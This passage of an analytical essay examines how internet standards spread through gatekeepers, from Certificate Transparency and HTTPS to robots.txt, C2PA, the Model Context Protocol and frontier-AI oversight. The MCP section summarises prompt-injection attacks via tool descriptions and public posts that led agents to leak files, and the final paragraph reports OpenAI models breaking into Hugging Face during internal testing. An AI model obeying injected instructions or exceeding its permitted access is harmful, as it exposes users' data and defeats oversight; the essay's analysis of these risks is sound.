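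6. Anyone can download the entries. A website's owner can look for certificates that it never ordered.

The operator could still cheat by deleting an embarrassing entry. The hash in step 5 exposes the deletion because it sits at the top of a tree of hashes. Suppose the log contains seven certificates, *d*₀ to *d*₆. The operator hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left.

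| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| One for each certificate | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *f*, *j* |
| Pairs | *g* = H(*a*, *b*), *h* = H(*c*, *d*), *i* = H(*e*, *f*) |
| Pairs of those | *k* = H(*g*, *h*), *l* = H(*i*, *j*) |
| Top | H(*k*, *l*) |

To prove that *d*₃ is in the log, the operator supplies *c*, *g* and *l*. The person checking hashes *d*₃ to get *d*, combines it with *c* to get *h*, then with *g* to get *k*, and then with *l*. If the result matches the signed top hash, the certificate is in the log. The proof grows very slowly as the log grows. For a billion certificates, it takes about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or less than a kilobyte.

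A similar proof shows that the log's earlier entries have not been changed. When the log had only the first four certificates, its top hash was *k*. Someone who saved *k* needs only *l* to confirm that the seven-certificate log still begins with the same four. If the operator had changed or removed *d*₂, this check would fail. An operator could show one version of the log to the public and another to a victim, but the two versions would have different signed top hashes, so people who compared them would have evidence of the fraud.

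Certificate Transparency logs make it likely that a website's owner will find out if an authority issues a false certificate for the site, but they don't prevent the authority from issuing one. Laurie and colleagues left it to others to decide how to respond.

### The browsers' decision

The IETF published the specification as an "experimental" document, which is not on the track to becoming an Internet Standard, but its formal status hardly mattered once Google began to enforce it. Google's *Certificate Transparency*, part of the documentation for Chrome's code, lists the stages. From January 2015, websites with the most expensive type of certificate lost a special mark in Chrome if the certificate was not logged. From June 2016, Chrome required logging for every new certificate from Symantec, then one of the largest authorities. Google's *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* announced that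 the rule would cover all certificates issued after 30 April 2018, six months later than first planned. That July, almost seven years after DigiNotar, Chrome began blocking unlogged ones, according to the US government notice *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*.

A certificate authority that refused to log its certificates would have been selling a product that the world's most popular browser rejected. Nearly all authorities agreed to comply before the deadline. Apple imposed a similar rule the same year, and Firefox followed in 2025.

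Symantec had its own rule because of what Google found in September 2015. A certificate for google.com that Google had not requested appeared in the logs, and SecurityWeek reported that it was there because of Chrome's January rule. Symantec investigated and admitted to 23 unauthorised test certificates. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, wrote that Google then found several more with "a few minutes of work" in the logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164 for existing domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains, which meant its first count had missed more than 99% of them.

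In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who ran a small certificate company, found more than 100 further wrongly issued certificates in the logs, according to SecurityWeek's *Symantec Revokes Wrongly Issued Certificates*. Some were for example.com, whose owner told Ayer that it had not authorised them. Others gave "test" as the name of both the organisation and its location in South Korea. Wilson's *Symantec*, an entry in Mozilla's public bug tracker, reproduces Ayer's list with a link to each certificate, so anyone could check the accusation.

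The investigation that followed found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper supervision and had known about their security problems for some time. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a schedule for removing trust in two steps, in April and October 2018. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, instead of building a new system that browsers would trust.

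Both DigiNotar and Symantec had regular outside audits. Public certificate logs added evidence that the issuing company did not control, and people could examine it without being appointed by an auditor. Christie and Schultz similarly examined public share prices on Nasdaq.

### The logs in 2026

In October 2026 a researcher reported that eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, had generated eight of its private keys so badly that anyone could work them out from its public certificates. The fault dated from April 2025, so for 18 months an attacker could have impersonated any website. Jackson reports in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Mozilla received the warning at 20:06 on 17 October and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59. According to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), Google blocked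 them in Chrome the same day without requiring users to update or restart.

Investigators could partly assess the damage this time, whereas at DigiNotar an empty log was worthless as evidence. The website *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) points out that the logs contained no certificates issued with the eight keys during those 18 months. Since the main browsers reject unlogged certificates, attackers could not have used the keys against people browsing with them. But many other programs do not check the logs, and attackers could have targeted their users without leaving a trace in the logs.

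The same month, attackers took over parts of the systems that run the national domains of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa, and obtained certificates for websites that were not theirs. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports that a search of the logs found 32 such certificates. *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) says that Google also used the logs to find affected organisations it had not known about.

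Certificate Transparency makes every name in a certificate public, so a company can reveal an unannounced product by ordering a certificate for the product's website. Google considered proposals to hide names but rejected them because a dishonest certificate authority could have hidden false certificates in the same way.

It also depends on a few very powerful companies. On 3 December 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome would stop trusting one widely used type of certificate authority key from 15 March 2027, giving affected websites just over three months to replace their certificates. The change may well be urgent, and no standards committee could have moved that quickly, but website owners had no vote on it. Google also runs a certificate authority, so it judges its own competitors. In the Symantec case, it limited this problem somewhat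 by debating its plan on a public forum and giving other browser makers its evidence to check.

### Encrypting the web

Websites could encrypt their traffic from the mid-1990s, using the forerunners of TLS, but for about 20 years most did so only on pages that handled passwords or payments. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30–45% of page loads in Chrome were encrypted in 2015, depending on the type of device, and 95–99% around 2020. Firefox's figures, used in ISRG's *10 years* (2025), are lower but rose similarly, from below 30% to about 80% in roughly five years.

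A website certificate used to cost money and take some effort to install. In September 2015 a nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), issued the first certificate from Let's Encrypt, a free service that lets software install and renew certificates. Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cisco, Akamai and the certificate company IdenTrust paid to start it. According to ISRG (2025), the service protected 762 million websites by late 2025.

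Browser makers meanwhile made it embarrassing not to encrypt. Google began labelling some unencrypted pages "Not secure" in 2017 and extended the label to all of them in July 2018. It is hard to tell how much the warnings and free certificates each contributed to the spread of encryption. Google had also started to favour encrypted sites slightly in its search results, and Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 had made surveillance a public issue. But site owners would have had little reason to adopt free certificates without the warnings, which would have been harsh on small sites if certificates had still cost money.

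Progress towards encrypting web traffic then stalled. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted page loads and found that for many of them switching "isn't disproportionately hard", but they hadn't paid attention to it. In October 2026 Google therefore changed Chrome to ask for permission before it opens an unencrypted public site. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, explain that the old label was the strongest warning a browser could give while unencrypted sites were still common. A trial had shown that the median user would now see less than one warning a week. In 2015, when more than half of page loads were unencrypted, the same rule would have produced far more warnings, and many people would probably have switched it off or changed browsers. A gatekeeper may therefore have to wait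 until most people comply with a standard before it can refuse those who don't.

### Standards that spread slowly

About half of Google's users still lack IPv6, the internet addressing system meant to replace IPv4. IPv4 has about 4.3 billion addresses, which is too few, while IPv6 has a practically unlimited number. But a network that adopts IPv6 still has to support IPv4 to reach everyone who has not switched, so it pays for both. Operators also found a cheaper way to deal with the shortage, by letting many devices share one address. The networks that switched fastest were often mobile operators that were short of addresses and so had their own reason to switch.

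From June 2016, Apple required every iPhone app to work on networks that had only IPv6. App makers complied because they had no other way onto the iPhone, but Apple could not make an internet provider in another country upgrade its equipment.

Few websites have adopted DNSSEC, a standard whose main specifications date from 2005. When someone types a web address, the domain name system looks up the number of the computer to contact, and an attacker who forges the answer can send the person elsewhere. DNSSEC adds signatures to the answers. About a third of internet users now have a provider that checks the signatures, but only around one in twenty .com addresses has them. Adding signatures creates a new risk for a website owner, because an expired signature makes the site unreachable for everyone whose provider checks. The benefit is modest because web encryption already stops many of the same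 attacks, and browsers never required DNSSEC.

More than half of .nl and .se addresses are signed with DNSSEC. The Dutch and Swedish registries, which manage those domains, gave discounts to companies that signed the addresses they sold. Those companies could sign addresses for thousands of customers at once, so small discounts led to widespread signing, which 20 years of advice to website owners had not achieved.

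Routing security is somewhere in between. Networks tell one another which addresses they can deliver traffic to, and for a long time they accepted these claims without checking them. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan and accidentally told networks worldwide to send YouTube's traffic to it, which took the site offline for about two hours. Under route-origin validation, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks reject announcements that conflict with the record.

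Since May 2024, more than half of the routes on the internet have had a signed record naming the network allowed to announce them. The record protects a route's owner only if other networks check it, and a network that checks mainly protects others. But a fairly small group of large carriers passes on much of the world's traffic, and most of them started rejecting invalid routes between 2019 and 2021. Mistaken announcements therefore spread much less far now, even though many smaller networks check nothing. An attacker can still get past the checks by forging an announcement that names the right network as the origin.

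### A file that crawlers can ignore

Since 1994, website owners have used a text file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages to leave alone. The IETF made it a Proposed Standard in 2022, and the standard states that the rules are not a form of access control. Search engines mostly obeyed because they needed pages to copy and the websites needed the visitors that search engines sent.

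A company that collects pages to train an AI model sends few visitors back, so it has less to lose by ignoring robots.txt. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, found that the share of AI crawlers' requests that were for pages disallowed by robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit profits from publishers' worries about such crawling, and some of the requests may have come from programs fetching a page at a user's request, which some AI companies say robots.txt does not cover. Most requests still complied, but the standard has no way to block those that do not.

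Enforcement of limits on AI crawlers has started to come from outside the robots.txt standard. In July 2025, Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking known AI crawlers by default for new customers. It can block crawlers that identify themselves, but has to guess whether a visitor that looks like an ordinary browser is a crawler in disguise. Developers that signed the copyright chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have also promised to obey robots.txt, so the Commission can now ask them whether they do.

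### Content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for recording where a picture, video or sound file came from. A camera or program attaches a signed record of how it made or edited the file. The record includes a hash of the contents, so later tampering can be detected. Adobe, OpenAI and Google attach these "content credentials" to images from their AI tools, and Google's Pixel 10 phone and some Leica, Sony and Nikon cameras attach them to photographs.

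Viewers see a credential only if the platform showing the file preserves and displays it. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its credentials intact, to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in a description they had to open. The same month the publication *Indicator* reported that it had posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which labelled about 30% of them. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own four of the eight platforms in the *Post*'s test, all sit on C2PA's steering committee.

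Social media platforms could act as gatekeepers for image credentials but have little reason to. Labels might make people scroll less, and a wrong label annoys the person who posted a genuine photograph. Platforms also can't reject pictures without credentials, because most genuine pictures have none. Chrome can reject a certificate without a timestamp only because every legitimate authority now supplies one. Anyone, including a faker, can remove a picture's credentials by taking a screenshot. The signatures can also be wrong. In 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a user got a camera to sign a picture it had not taken.

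A California law passed in 2025 requires large platforms to show users the provenance data in uploaded files and forbids the platforms from knowingly removing it. Both requirements take effect in January 2027.

### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way for AI applications to connect to tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's files. Connecting 10 applications to 100 tools takes up to 1,000 separate pieces of software without a shared protocol, but only 110 with one. Because MCP saved adopters work from the first day, even Anthropic's competitors took it up readily, OpenAI in March 2025 and Google and Microsoft soon afterwards.

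The security problems with the Model Context Protocol (MCP) came to light after people had started using it. The first version did not specify how a tool's server should check who was connecting, and Anthropic added rules for this only in March 2025. In April the security company Invariant Labs showed that an attacker could hide instructions in a tool's description, which the AI model reads but the user usually does not. In May it showed that a message posted on a public software project could lead an AI agent to copy private files into public view. That summer another company, Knostic, found 1,862 MCP servers exposed on the internet. All 119 that it examined listed their tools without requiring a login. In September an attacker added a line to a popular email tool that sent the attacker a copy of every message. Users had come to trust the tool over more than a dozen harmless versions.

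Some of these problems were faults in the specification, and later versions fixed them. Others arose because people ignored good advice, or because AI agents cannot reliably distinguish data from instructions. Publishing the protocol early let outsiders find the problems within months, but by then thousands of servers were already running.

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Linux Foundation's new Agentic AI Foundation, whose board chair works for Amazon. By February 2026 it had 146 members, including JPMorgan Chase, Huawei and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The transfer reassures competitors that Anthropic will not change the protocol to suit itself, but it does not by itself make servers more secure. The makers of the most popular AI applications are better placed to improve security, because they choose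 which tools to list in their directories and could refuse those that fail a security test.

### Who pays, who benefits and who can refuse

| Standard | Who pays | Who benefits | Who can refuse those who don't comply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | Certificate authorities, log operators | Website owners and users | A few browser makers | Nearly universal for certificates that browsers trust |
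| Web encryption | Websites, though little since 2015 | Users | Browser makers, at first by warnings | 95–99% of page loads in Chrome |
| IPv6 | Network operators | Mainly networks short of addresses | Nobody | About half of Google's users |
| DNSSEC | Domain owners and internet providers | Users | Nobody in practice | About 5% of .com addresses signed |
| Route-origin checks | Networks | Mostly other networks | Large carriers | More than half of routes signed, checking uneven |
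| robots.txt | AI companies that give up data | Publishers | Cloudflare and similar companies, in part | Most crawlers obey, a growing share do not |
| C2PA credentials | Toolmakers and platforms | Viewers | Platforms, which rarely do | Many tools attach them, few viewers see them |
| Model Context Protocol | Software developers | The same developers | Makers of AI applications | Fast adoption, uneven security |

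MCP spread without any pressure because the companies that paid to implement it also benefited. Safety requirements for frontier AI mostly resemble the standards in the other rows, where one company pays and the safety benefit goes to someone else. Among those standards, the ones that became nearly universal had a small number of gatekeepers who were willing to refuse anyone who didn't comply. C2PA has also had few gatekeepers, but they have not been willing to do this. Eight cases can't establish a rule, and browser makers may have chosen to enforce standards that would have succeeded anyway. But encryption spread slowly for 20 years and then quickly for five, which is hard to explain without the browser makers' enforcement.

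Browser makers were willing to reject certificates partly because doing so caused little disruption. Users blame the browser if someone steals their password, whereas a website with a rejected certificate can get another from a different authority, often free and within minutes. Checking was also easy, because software verifies a timestamp in a fraction of a second and gets the same result every time.

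### Possible gatekeepers for frontier AI

Cloud providers look like the strongest candidates to enforce a frontier AI standard. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing power, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell much of it. They also run the marketplaces where many businesses buy access to models, and could decline to list a model that lacked evidence of testing. But Google develops its own models, Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI. The largest developers are also building their own data centres.

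Apple and Google could remove an AI app from their stores, as Apple threatened to do over IPv6, but they have been reluctant to use this power against large companies. In January 2026 three US senators asked them to remove X and its chatbot Grok after users generated sexualised pictures of real people without their consent, but both apps stayed in the stores. Removing the apps would not have cut anyone off, since people can use a chatbot through its website. To keep an open-weight model from spreading, a hosting site such as Hugging Face would have to refuse it before anyone downloaded it. Insurers and large customers can apply some of the same pressure, within the limits of their contracts.

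Even a willing gatekeeper, such as a marketplace, would have nothing to check automatically, because AI has no equivalent of the signed timestamp and software can't judge whether a 200-page safety report is adequate. A public log could fill part of this gap. Before testing a model, a developer would record the tests it planned to run and a hash identifying the exact version. Afterwards it would record the results, or a hash of them if they contained dangerous details. A marketplace could then automatically refuse any version without a complete set of entries, and a developer could not quietly drop a test that went badly, because the plan would already be public.

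Like a certificate log, this would show that a test had taken place, but not that it was any good. It would also need people to read it. Certificate Transparency works well because Google recognises a false certificate for google.com at once and has a strong reason to complain. Nobody has quite the same ability and incentive to spot a false entry about a developer's safety test. Outside evaluators could check that the log reported their findings correctly, and business customers could check that the version they received was the one in the log. Members of the public who might be harmed by a badly tested model would not know which entry to look at, so somebody would have to pay researchers to check the log for them.

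Rejecting a frontier model would also be harder than rejecting a certificate. When Google rejected Symantec's certificates, dozens of other authorities could supply replacements. A cloud marketplace that rejected one of the three or four best models would lose customers unless its competitors rejected it too. Browser makers faced a milder version of this problem and solved it by moving gradually, starting with one type of certificate and one company that had already broken the rules.

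A developer can also run a dangerous model for months without selling it to anyone. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested internally, so no marketplace, app store or customer could refuse them. If a developer rents its computing power, the provider could intervene at that stage, but a developer that owns its data centres has no outside gatekeeper before release unless the law creates one.
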